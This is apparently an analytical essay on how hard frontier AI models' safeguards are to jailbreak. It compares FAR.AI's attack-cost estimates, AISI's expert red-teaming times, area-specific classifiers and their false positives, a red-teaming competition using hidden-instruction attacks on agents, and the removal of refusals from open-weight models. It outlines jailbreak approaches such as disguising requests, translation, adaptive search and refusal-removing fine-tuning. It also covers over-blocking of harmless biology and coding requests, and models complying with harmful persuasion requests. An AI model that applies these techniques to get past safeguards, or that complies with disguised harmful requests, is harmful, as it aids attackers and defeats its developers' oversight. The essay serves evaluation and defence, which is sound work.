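The costs cover payments for using the model and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They leave out the work of building the library, the expert's time and any accounts lost to bans. A real attacker would also need a way to tell which answers were good. FAR.AI used its checklists for this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore describes the figures as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not a market price.

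Dollar costs also depend on the method of calculation. The announcement gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok in cybersecurity, but a table in the full report gives $206 for the same model and risk area. The figures probably differ because the $24 is FAR.AI's total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, while the $206 comes from a more elaborate estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and wants to be sure it works.

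### What zero in a thousand rules out

The library could still contain many universal jailbreaks even though none turned up in 1,000 random draws. If a share p of all combinations worked, the chance of missing them every time would be (1 − p)^1,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of combinations would pass FAR.AI's test. In a library of 100 million combinations, that limit still allows about 300,000 that work.

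To turn this limit into dollars, Timm and colleagues multiply four quantities:

price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried per find × allowance for near-duplicates

For the second quantity, they assume that an attacker tries each combination on 8 requests, drops it unless at least 4 work, and tests the rest on 95 more, for 103 in total. A sample of 103 gives an 80% chance of accepting an attack that works 85% of the time and a 5% chance of accepting one that works 75% of the time. If a share s of combinations passes the first test, the attacker sends an average of 8 + 95s requests per combination.

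The number of combinations tried per find is the number tested divided by the number expected to pass both stages. When none pass, Timm and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by using −ln(0.05), or about 3, which is the largest expected number of successes that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none. For 1,000 combinations tested, this gives about 334 per find.

The allowance for near-duplicates raises the cost when most of the working jailbreaks are versions of the same idea. An attacker searching at random is less likely to find one weakness that has ten variants than to find at least one of ten unrelated weaknesses.

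The appendix gives a total of over $14,200 but no price per request, so we have to infer the price from the number of requests. If the attacker tests all 334 combinations on 103 requests each, the total is about 34,400 requests at about 41 cents each. If the attacker screens the combinations first and none pass, the total is about 2,700 requests at more than $5 each. That price seems far too high, because FAR.AI's random search sent Grok at least 40,000 requests at about 9 cents each.

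The bound therefore appears to be the price of testing every combination in full. Two other details support this. The bound stays between $12,500 and $14,200 for every screening rule the researchers tried, although a cheap screen should lower it considerably. It is also the same for all the models, although their prices differ, and applies even to Grok and Gemini in biology, where random search found nothing.

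If this is right, FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold gap compares two different kinds of cost, because the $58 for Grok comes from a search that did use screening. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who skips screening. In the areas where random search succeeded, it ranges from $719 to $954 for Grok and from $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. By these estimates, the two strongest models cost at least 15 times as much to break as Grok, but perhaps only about twice as much as Gemini in its most expensive area. The number of draws follows a similar pattern, with at least 334 for the strongest models, 16 for Grok and 56 for Gemini.

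These gaps are lower bounds, so the true ones could be much larger. The models ranked in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried. But the bound depends partly on how long FAR.AI searched. Ten thousand failed draws would have raised it about tenfold, even with the same models.

It is also a bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker who tried 100 would have about a 26% chance of finding one that worked.

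### Why AISI succeeded where FAR.AI did not

AISI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards in several rounds and, according to OpenAI, found universal jailbreaks in each. This would contradict FAR.AI's result only if AISI's jailbreaks were common among the combinations FAR.AI could have sampled, and there is little reason to think they were.

One difference is that FAR.AI used only static attacks. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive methods, including boundary point jailbreaking, an automated search that AISI researchers announced in February 2026. Such a search can find prompts that no combination of FAR.AI's 67 techniques would produce, so FAR.AI could not have found them by drawing more combinations at random.

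The two teams also had different access. AISI's team could see the same internal information as OpenAI's other testers and also knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. FAR.AI used the ordinary programming interface and saw only the replies. FAR.AI's attacks were conversations with scripted messages, while some of AISI's jailbreaks worked in long tasks where the model acted as an agent.

The two teams also tested different versions of the safeguards. By the July launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, and FAR.AI tested the model after that, in the week of 13 July. AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks, so these fixes probably explain less of the difference than the methods do. We can't say how much each contributed, because nobody has run AISI's attacks with FAR.AI's access, or FAR.AI's attacks with AISI's access.

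Together, the results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol resists combinations of publicly known techniques well but adaptive experts with inside information poorly. Neither team tested a skilled outsider who adapts but can't see inside the system, which may be the most important case. Gleave is fairly optimistic. After a decade of doubting that anyone would solve this kind of problem, he told The Cognitive Revolution that defenders with the right technologies now seem to have the advantage in stopping models from giving detailed help with harmful projects over many messages. AISI's results could reasonably support the opposite conclusion, that attackers have the advantage.

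### Making results comparable

Much of this uncertainty comes from facts that testers usually know but often don't publish. To interpret how long a safeguard took to break, we need the hours spent by everyone who tried, including those who failed, along with their experience, the tools they already had and the rule for ending the test. Testers should say whether a success rate is measured per reply, per request or per whole task, and how many attempts were allowed. They should also report the date and version of the model, which safeguards were on, what the attackers could see, whether they could adapt, any repairs made during the test, and the grader's false positive and false negative rates.

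The report should also give the share of harmless requests that the system blocks, because a model that refused everything would rank first for robustness. When FAR.AI sent Fable 5 harmful requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's service blocked all of them before the model produced any text. It may also block many harmless requests. Gleave said that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and passed him to a less capable Claude model.

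The main dispute is over how long adaptive experts would need without privileged access, and better reporting would not settle it. A realistic test with ordinary accounts, like the one suggested earlier for monitoring, would need a comparison group to answer that question. Several teams of similar skill would attack the same models in random order, with the same limit on hours. Half the teams would use ordinary accounts, and half would have the access that AISI gets. The teams would record every attempt, and specialists would compare the answers the teams obtained with those of an unprotected model and of the best freely available one.

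Repeating the search would make the times much more informative. Under the same simple assumption about luck as before, the highest plausible average time is well over 100 times the lowest after one break, but less than four times the lowest after ten. The gap between the two groups' times would show how far AISI's hours understate the protection on the public service. The comparison with freely available models would show whether the successful teams had gained anything that mattered.

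Such a test would be expensive but not unusually large. Twenty teams, each spending up to 80 hours on each of three models, would use at most 4,800 team-hours. If each team were one expert, that would be about as much time as participants spent on Anthropic's first bounty for its classifiers.

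## Why some risk areas are better protected than others

Most of the encouraging evidence about safeguards comes from biology. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the rise from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours for biological misuse, and Anthropic's longest red-teaming programmes used questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Supporters of layered safeguards see this progress as a sign that the methods work. A sceptic can reply that it only shows what happens when developers concentrate on one area. Both may be right, since that effort might be what makes safeguards work. The dispute is over whether the same effort would also protect other areas, with trade-offs that developers and their customers would accept.

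On a single model, AISI's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for a kind of misuse outside biology and 5 hours to find one for biological misuse. Both jailbreaks met AISI's strict definition. The model's general ability and the developer's overall skill cannot explain the gap, because both were the same in each case.

Luck could explain some of the gap between the two search times. If each figure comes from one search, and the two areas were equally hard to break, there would still be about a 1 in 31 chance of the biological search taking at least 30 times as long. But AISI also reports that jailbreaks outside biology are often much easier to find, so this model was probably not an exception. A bigger limitation is that AISI doesn't name the other kind of misuse. Finding a jailbreak in ten minutes would be alarming if it allowed cyberattacks, but less so if it allowed something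 the developer had barely tried to prevent.

Protection also varies within a single area. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests directly, without a jailbreak, although it doesn't say how many or in which areas. An attacker who needs only those answers doesn't need five hours or an expert. The time it takes to find a universal jailbreak is therefore a poor guide to how long an attacker needs to get any one answer.

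### Two versions of Grok

FAR.AI's leaderboard counts universal jailbreaks separately in five areas because different areas attract different attackers, according to The Cognitive Revolution. For example, a ransomware gang has no use for a jailbreak that works only on questions about pathogens.

Using their expert-guided search, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas (chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), they found at least about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. Cyber was the cheapest area to break on Grok 4.5.

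If the two versions of Grok had been equally easy to break in biology, and the ten jailbreaks were independent, the chance of finding all ten on the older version would have been about one in a thousand. But they probably weren't independent, because the expert kept reusing techniques that tended to work. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, may have blocked all ten by fixing a single weakness that they all exploited. The result is therefore better evidence that the biology safeguards improved than that Grok 4.5's are robust.

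The high miss rate of FAR.AI's graders in biology also makes that area look safer relative to the other four than it is. This matters less when comparing the two versions of Grok, since the same graders judged both.

Many of the expert's combinations worked in three or more areas. On Grok 4.5, those areas never included biology. If a prompt gets past the safeguards on explosives, chemistry and hacking but fails on biology, the developer has probably added protection for biology that the other areas lack.

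Other companies have done better outside biology. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks in any of the five areas. The methods therefore work outside biology too, and a company can protect all five areas against combinations of known techniques. It is harder to explain why most of the progress came in biology first.

### Classifiers built for one area

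The simplest explanation is that developers built their best classifiers for biology and left other areas to refusal training, which experts can usually get past. AISI notes that a monitoring model may cover only one category of malicious requests, as Anthropic's first deployed classifiers did.

This would explain why AISI's experts needed 10 minutes for the non-biological requests and 5 hours for the biological ones. For the non-biological requests, they might have had to get past only the model's training, while for the biological ones they would also have had to disguise the requests from a classifier trained to recognise the subject. But the developer may also have trained the model on many more examples of biological requests to refuse, and AISI's times don't separate the two causes.

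A further test could show whether the biological classifier or the model's training explains the difference in protection. The developer would switch off the classifier and let experts who had not seen the model before attack it again. If they found a biological jailbreak in minutes, the classifier was providing most of the protection. If they still needed hours, the difference came from the model's training. OpenAI has already given AISI versions of its models with individual safeguards switched off, so a test like this is practical.

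Even a clear result would not explain why the developer chose to protect some areas more than others. A developer could apply Anthropic's method outside biology by writing a list of rules for fraud or explosives and training a classifier on it, but that classifier might block far more legitimate work than one for biology.

### The cost of blocking harmless requests

AISI suggests that areas with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend. Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be.

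Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests in the area it protects. If that area makes up 0.1% of harmless traffic, the classifier wrongly blocks about 0.001% of all requests. If the area makes up 10%, the classifier wrongly blocks about 0.1%, a hundred times as many, even though its error rate is the same. For comparison, Anthropic's finished system for CBRN questions flagged about 0.05% of live traffic, half the share that would be wrongly blocked in the larger area alone.

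To block as few harmless requests in the larger area as in the smaller one, the developer would need a classifier that wrongly blocks only one in 10,000 of the larger area's harmless requests. It could build a better classifier, which is difficult, or make the existing one less sensitive, which lets more attacks through.

False positives also make it harder to find and ban attackers. Suppose a million requests include ten harmful ones in each area, and the classifier catches nine of the ten in each. In the smaller area it also flags 10 harmless requests, so nearly half of the cases that reach a human reviewer are real misuse. In the larger area it also flags 1,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one case in a hundred is real misuse. The argument for layered safeguards depends heavily on noticing attackers early, which would be much harder for account reviewers in the larger area.

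The example exaggerates the problem if most harmless requests in the larger area are easy to recognise as harmless. A question about web page layout counts as programming but looks nothing like a cyberattack. The size of the problem depends on how many harmless requests resemble harmful ones, and a large area may have fewer of those than you would expect from its size.

The need to avoid blocking harmless users also doesn't justify all of the weak results. Timm and colleagues had outside experts check half of their test requests for legitimate uses, and rewrote any that could be made to sound innocent without changing the substance. Cyber was still Grok 4.5's weakest area. SpaceXAI could forbid requests like these with little loss to security professionals, although a classifier sensitive enough to detect disguised versions would also flag some harmless requests.

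### Biology is dual use too

Biology may have looked easy to protect because developers at first protected only a small part of it. Few people have a harmless reason to ask how to turn a pathogen into a weapon. Once a model can help with advanced research, the developer also has to worry about work that is useful to both weapon-makers and ordinary scientists.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), developing a treatment can require handling something dangerous. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers exploit this overlap by presenting dangerous tasks as normal research.

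Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious user help that was unavailable elsewhere, so it launched the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. It then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the August update sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model, which suggests that most of the questions blocked at launch were ones Anthropic was later willing to let Fable 5 answer.

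Some of biology's protection on Fable 5 therefore came from refusing nearly everything, which any developer could do in any area. The update is a better sign that the method works, because it shows that a developer can make a crude classifier more precise. But Anthropic published no attack results with the announcement. It says only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, so it is unclear whether the narrower version is easier to get past.

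Fable 5 still doesn't answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that professional biologists and drug developers can't use it for their research. Anthropic plans to rely on identity checks for these users. Its Life Sciences Verification Program already lets approved professionals use some of its models with less restrictive biology safeguards.

### When attack and defence are the same work

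This problem is much larger in cybersecurity, because many people write and repair software for a living. Anthropic divides requests into four categories for Fable 5's cyber classifiers.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it until the company can limit access to people it trusts |
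| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, investigating an attack | Allow it, though the margin will catch some requests by mistake |

Anthropic categorizes activities by how much they help attackers compared with defenders. It accepts that every security skill can serve both, and that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits. For example, penetration testers may try to evade a client's security software to see whether anyone notices. Anthropic still blocks requests for help with this because the technique is so common in real attacks and so harmful when it succeeds.

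Much of the work of attack and defence is identical until the last step. Someone searching a program for flaws does the same thing whether they plan to repair them or use them to break in. A defender may write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix. Even the repair can help attackers, who can study a published patch to learn what was wrong and then look for systems that don't have it installed.

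A safety margin helps developers cope with this uncertainty. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, clearly harmful ones score at least 80, and a good disguise can lower a score by 20 points. With a blocking threshold of 80, many disguised requests will get through. Lowering the threshold to 60 stops disguises of that strength, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 60 and 80. An attacker who gets a request just under the new threshold usually obtains something relatively harmless.

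The width of the margin matters much more where many harmless requests fall inside it. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the classifier it added in June caused more false positives in routine coding and debugging. A programmer may need debugging help dozens of times a day, so even a small increase is noticeable.

Safeguards that block defenders can also leave flaws in software for criminals to find. Anthropic cites the security community's long-standing view that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find flaws and disclose them responsibly. For this reason, a developer could reasonably accept weaker protection in cyber than in biology, so some of the gap may be deliberate.

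AISI's jailbreaks extracted information that the developer's own policies prohibited, so its 10-minute result doesn't reflect a decision to permit more in that area, whatever the area was. A company may make such a decision, but that doesn't explain why its prohibitions are so much easier to get past in one area than another.

### Differences in effort

Some of the best evidence that effort matters comes from comparing different companies' safeguards against biological misuse. AISI needed 30 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one recent model, and more than ten times as long on another developer's recent model. Harmless biology questions are presumably about as common at both companies, and the harm is equally easy to define, so the companies must have safeguarded their models differently. This fits AISI's view that robustness depends mostly on effort.

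The companies with the strongest results have also worked on the problem for longer. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the most robust safeguards they tested to more than a year of development. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of protection with ChatGPT Agent, a system that takes actions for its user, in July 2025.

Safeguard work began where it did partly because of company thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which developers have promised stronger protection. Anthropic's standard for Opus 4 concerned CBRN weapons, so it needed a safeguard there first. As models became more useful to hackers, cyber received more attention. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cyber safeguards.

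This kind of effort also seems to help outside biology. AISI's experts needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, compared with five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for the other category in the institute's comparison. The models and the testers' access may have differed, and the 10-minute result may not have been for cyber. Still, the six-hour result suggests that safeguards outside biology can slow an expert down too.

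Developers may have put their effort into biology partly because it was easy to protect, with few harmless requests that would be blocked by mistake. In that case, the same effort would achieve less elsewhere. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of two companies within biology, but that comparison doesn't show how much a similar effort would achieve in fraud or cyber.

Thresholds can also leave some risk areas less protected. Most thresholds concern harms that could kill many people or disrupt whole systems. Fraud usually harms one victim at a time, so a company that follows its thresholds may never have to build a strong safeguard against fraud, even if the total damage is large.

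### When harm is hard to define

A classifier needs examples labelled harmful or harmless, and people have to agree on the labels. Timm and colleagues found that experts mostly agreed that the technical requests in biology, cyber, and radiological and nuclear threats were clearly aimed at misuse. The experts disagreed more about chemistry and explosives, where a request that doesn't state its purpose may come from a student or an industrial engineer.

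However, expert agreement doesn't explain Grok's results, because the experts agreed about cyber and it was still Grok's easiest area to break. When the researchers asked the models to classify chemistry and explosives requests, the models labelled almost all of them harmful, and they seldom answered any without a jailbreak. The models could usually identify a plainly worded request as harmful, but their protection failed once someone disguised the request or added pressure to answer.

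Unclear definitions probably matter more for persuasion, where the same words can be acceptable or harmful depending on the cause they are used to promote. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people of views ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. On clearly harmful subjects, including terrorism and child sexual abuse, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade in fewer than 10% of cases. On conspiracy theories and undermining human control of AI, they refused only 15 to 20% of the time.

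These two companies have therefore made more progress in areas where nearly everyone agrees about the harm. But they may have chosen to let their models argue for unpopular or false beliefs, because blocking such arguments would interfere with fiction, debate practice and politics. It's impossible to tell from refusal rates whether they made that choice or failed to distinguish harmful requests from acceptable ones.

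### Extremism, child safety and fraud

The same experiment also provides evidence about areas that jailbreak testers examine less. In FAR.AI's earlier tests, from August 2025, leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many complied when asked to try to persuade someone else to commit it. Even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. Developers had apparently trained their models much more thoroughly to refuse requests for help than requests for persuasion, which may also explain AISI's unprotected requests.

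By February 2026, Kowal and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had largely closed this gap on clearly harmful subjects, while Google's had widened. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of the requests, including those about child sexual abuse, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used no jailbreak, but their instructions described the exercise as a research study and urged the model to be persuasive. When they removed both statements, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time.

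Gemini 3 Pro's behavior also depended on how much it reasoned before answering. It tried to persuade in about 90% of the clearly harmful cases at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both settings. A safeguard that works mainly at the high setting gives little protection if an attacker can choose the low one.

Google's results also varied widely from one release to the next, with no clear trend, which suggests that progress in such areas can disappear if a company doesn't test for it each time. All of these models now have successors, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The rates also measure whether a model complies with an ordinary request, which is a much easier test than AISI's or FAR.AI's jailbreaks. A model that refuses every plain request about extremism may still comply within minutes when a skilled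 attacker uses a jailbreak.

Claude and GPT did well in the persuasion test and Gemini did not, as on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Timm and colleagues argue that a company with weak safeguards in its most heavily defended areas probably has weak ones elsewhere too. Google's results fit this argument, but two tests from the same research organisation are not much to generalise from.

Fraud is harder to judge from the same evidence. FAR.AI's five areas don't include it, and Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the activities it lists as out of scope and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't say which applies to fraud. Legitimate and fraudulent requests can be almost identical. A bank and someone impersonating it might both ask for a polite message telling customers to confirm a payment.

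FAR.AI also did not test self-harm, where the hours an expert needs to break a safeguard would be the wrong measure. The person at risk is often the user, who may have neither the desire nor the skill to defeat a safeguard. Developers need to know how a model responds in long, ordinary conversations with someone in distress, and they can't learn much about that from a red-teamer's search for a universal jailbreak.

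### Other languages

Comparisons between areas may also depend on the language of the test. If a classifier handles a language poorly, translating requests into that language might get an attacker past it in every area, even one it protects well in English, such as biology.

Anthropic tries to prevent this by translating some of its training examples, and Timm and colleagues recommend that developers test in several languages. Their library of attacks included translation, but they withheld the names of individual techniques from the published results, so readers can't see how often translation worked. Neither their counts nor AISI's times are broken down by language. To learn whether biology is also better protected in languages other than English, testers would have to give the same model the same requests in several languages and check that, without safeguards, its answers were equally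 accurate in each.

### Testing whether the methods carry over

The most convincing test would start in an area without its own classifier, such as fraud. Several experts would measure how long it takes them to find a universal jailbreak. The developer would then build a fraud classifier using the methods it used for biology, and a second group of equally skilled experts, who had not seen the first group's attacks, would repeat the test. Both groups would also attack another area where the developer had not changed the safeguards. If the time rose from minutes to hours in fraud but stayed the same in the other area, the classifier would be the likely cause. If it rose equally in both, the model had probably become harder to break in general.

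The two versions of Grok come close to this design by accident, because the safeguards improved in biology but not in the other areas. However, FAR.AI used attacks chosen in advance, and it doesn't report what SpaceXAI changed. In a proper test, the experts would adapt their attacks and the developer would record every change to its safeguards.

The testers would also need to measure false positives within the area. Developers often report the share of all traffic that their classifiers block, which can hide a high rate of false positives in a single area. If biology makes up 0.1% of requests, a classifier that blocks every biology question will block only 0.1% of traffic. Specialists should collect real requests from people who work in the area, such as bank staff who write to customers about suspicious payments, and count how many get a useful answer.

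The methods would have carried over only if experts needed hours to get past the new classifier and most of those bank staff still got the help they asked for. The developer would then have to keep both results as it released new models and attackers learned from the old ones. If it could hold experts off that long only by refusing nearly every request, as Anthropic initially did with biology on Fable 5, the sceptic would have the better explanation of biology's early success.

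## Whether weakly protected models undo the protection of strong ones

If one model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can try another. If the second model gives the same help, the harm still happens, and the first developer's legitimate customers have put up with false positives for no benefit. According to this substitution argument, even a perfect safeguard would achieve little if another developer had none.

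The argument depends on how capable the next-best model is. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack succeeds 10% of the time without AI and 40% of the time with the strongest model. If the next-best model raises the rate only to 15%, a perfect safeguard on the strongest model prevents 25 of the 30 percentage points that model would have added. If the next-best model raises the rate to 38%, the same safeguard prevents only 2. We therefore need to know both how easily the other models' safeguards can be broken and what those models can do once they are.

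### How much developers differ

The AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked recent models from two developers with the same kind of biological requests, and its experts needed far more time to find a universal jailbreak for one than for the other. AISI attributes such gaps mainly to companies' effort, and partly to their decisions about which systems get the best safeguards. One company may therefore offer both well-protected and poorly protected models, so an attacker might not have to switch companies to find a weaker one. In its own tests, FAR.AI also found a wide gap between developers.

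AISI doesn't say whether its two models were equally capable, so we can't tell how good a substitute the less protected one was. Using a poorly protected closed model also carries some risk for the attacker, because its developer can still read the conversations, ban the account and fix the weakness.

### Does capability bring robustness?

The substitution argument would be much weaker if more capable models were harder to break, because any model worth switching to would then also resist attack. A competition that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, sponsored by AISI and several developers, gives some evidence on whether they are.

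According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models for prizes worth $171,800. Each model acted as an assistant with simulated tools in 44 settings, each with rules. Participants did not know which model they faced. They tried to make it break a particular rule, for example by revealing private records or writing malicious code. They either asked directly or hid instructions in material the assistant would read. Software judged the results immediately, and AISI's experts ruled on appeals.

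About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts worked, and participants got every model to do every forbidden thing they asked of it. Direct attacks, which are closer to a jailbreak, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while attacks using hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1%.

AISI then compared the models' resistance to some of these attacks with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). More capable models were slightly more robust on average, but there were many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on standard tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to break. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different robustness.

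The sample is small, and if AISI used the 19 models that Gray Swan tested after the competition, the true share could be from zero to about 45%, at 95% confidence. The result rules out a close link between capability and robustness, though not a moderate one. The models are also old. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six later rounds of a Gray Swan competition limited to hidden instructions. Repeating the comparison on those results would show whether the link is still weak. For now, there is little reason to expect a capable model to be robust unless its developer has worked on robustness.

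Weak models could also undermine strong ones by giving attackers a place to practise. In the competition, attacks that beat the most robust models tended to work on the others too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. An attacker could therefore develop attacks on a company's older or less protected model and try whatever works on its best one. Practising on an open-weight model would be safest, because nobody can ban the attacker's account. Practice would help less against a classifier that the developer runs only with the stronger model.

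### Why released weights are hard to protect

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without its classifiers and train it not to refuse requests. AISI found that its experts broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed models, and about as quickly as less well-defended closed ones. For someone who only wants an answer, a weakly protected closed model may be as convenient as an open one.

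The developer of a closed model can correct a mistake after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month, because it cannot recall the copies.

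Attackers can use models that others have already modified to remove the tendency to refuse, a process usually called "abliteration." CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) counted more than 8,000 listings for "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The count shows that such models are easy to find, but it is a poor measure of how much harm they could do, because many of the listings are probably duplicates or models too weak to be dangerous.

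Researchers have tried to train models whose safeguards survive this kind of tampering. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that current off-the-shelf methods typically fail against the full range of changes a user can make, including further training, direct edits to the parameters and merging with other models. It therefore recommends that developers deliberately train a model to be harmful before releasing it, to see what the worst version could do. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make undoing it expensive.

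Closed models are partly exposed to the same problem if their developers let customers fine-tune them. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers removed safeguards through a fine-tuning service. Even harmless training data can weaken refusals, so a customer may weaken them by accident. The developer can check the training data, screen the modified model's answers and close the account, none of which is possible with a downloaded copy. But a classifier that checks training data may miss harmful examples that look innocent. If it does, the attacker has a model that no longer needs a jailbreak, and only the classifiers outside the model and the account checks remain to prevent misuse.

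### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Some developers remove harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns it and can't reveal it, even if a user switches off its refusals.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on data from which text on dual-use biology had been removed. These models did as well as others on general tests but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They still did poorly after up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the missing material. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering needed less than 1% of the computation used for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

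An attacker with more text and computing power could presumably go further. But they would first have to find the material the filter had removed and know that it was worth teaching the model, which is hard for the novices that biological safeguards mainly aim to stop. Filtering probably does less against someone who already has the right documents and can include them in a prompt.

Other attempts have done worse. Casper and colleagues report that one version of filtering had no useful effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss models. They can't compare this precisely with the successful cases, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. Filtering seems to work best when it covers a whole field of science, and to fail when the target is a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxic language. Larger models can learn more from less data, so they may need much stricter filters.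 A developer may not discover that a filter was too weak until the end of a long and expensive training run.

Cybersecurity may be the hardest case for data filtering, because removing the text that helps attackers could also make a model useless to defenders. So even if every open-weight developer filtered its data well, filtering would probably do less in cybersecurity than in biology to keep weakly protected models from substituting for strongly protected ones.

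### What government tests found

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, soon after its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 cyber requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. It still refused most of them when testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten long tasks that involved building working exploits. Its training had apparently taught it to recognise a malicious purpose when one was stated, but attackers don't need to state one.

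GLM-5.2 also answered a larger number of sensitive biology questions than the US models CAISI compared it with, and in more detail. CAISI ran the US models with the safeguards that ordinary customers encounter, including classifiers. It did not check whether the biology answers were correct.

These results understate how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because CAISI only changed the prompts and left the model's refusal training in place. They are still informative about attackers who lack the skill or equipment to do more than change prompts. CAISI needed powerful data-centre servers to run the model, and many people would use a hosted version instead, where the host can add its own safeguards.

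In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had made the model available on 16 July and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

Mindgard, which sells AI security services, later said it had jailbroken two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and obtained material on biological weapons, assassinations and cyberattacks. But Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* (2026) reports that Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work. Moonshot told the BBC that it was reviewing the findings and talking to Mindgard, while CBS News later reported that Mindgard had received no reply. No outside body appears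 to have confirmed the biological claims, and the government test of Kimi K3 covered only cyber. That test makes it easy to believe that a Kimi model can be jailbroken, but Mindgard's work doesn't show whether the model can provide information that makes an attack more likely to succeed.

### Whether the weaker model is good enough

The same government tests give the best evidence against a simple version of the substitution argument. Kimi K3 was willing to help with attacks but was much worse at them than the leading US models. The institutes ran the US models without their outer safeguards to measure what they could do. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. *China's Kimi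 K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that their overall scores averaged 76.2%, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. An attacker who needed this kind of Chrome exploit would have gained little by switching to Kimi K3.

Kimi K3 might have helped an attacker a good deal against an easier target. The institutes also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate were one in ten and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The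 simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. At a real company, a clumsy attempt could alert security staff and make the next one less likely to succeed.

The size of the gap also varies by task in CAISI's earlier results for GLM-5.2. The scores are percentages, again with the US models' outer safeguards switched off.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
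|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
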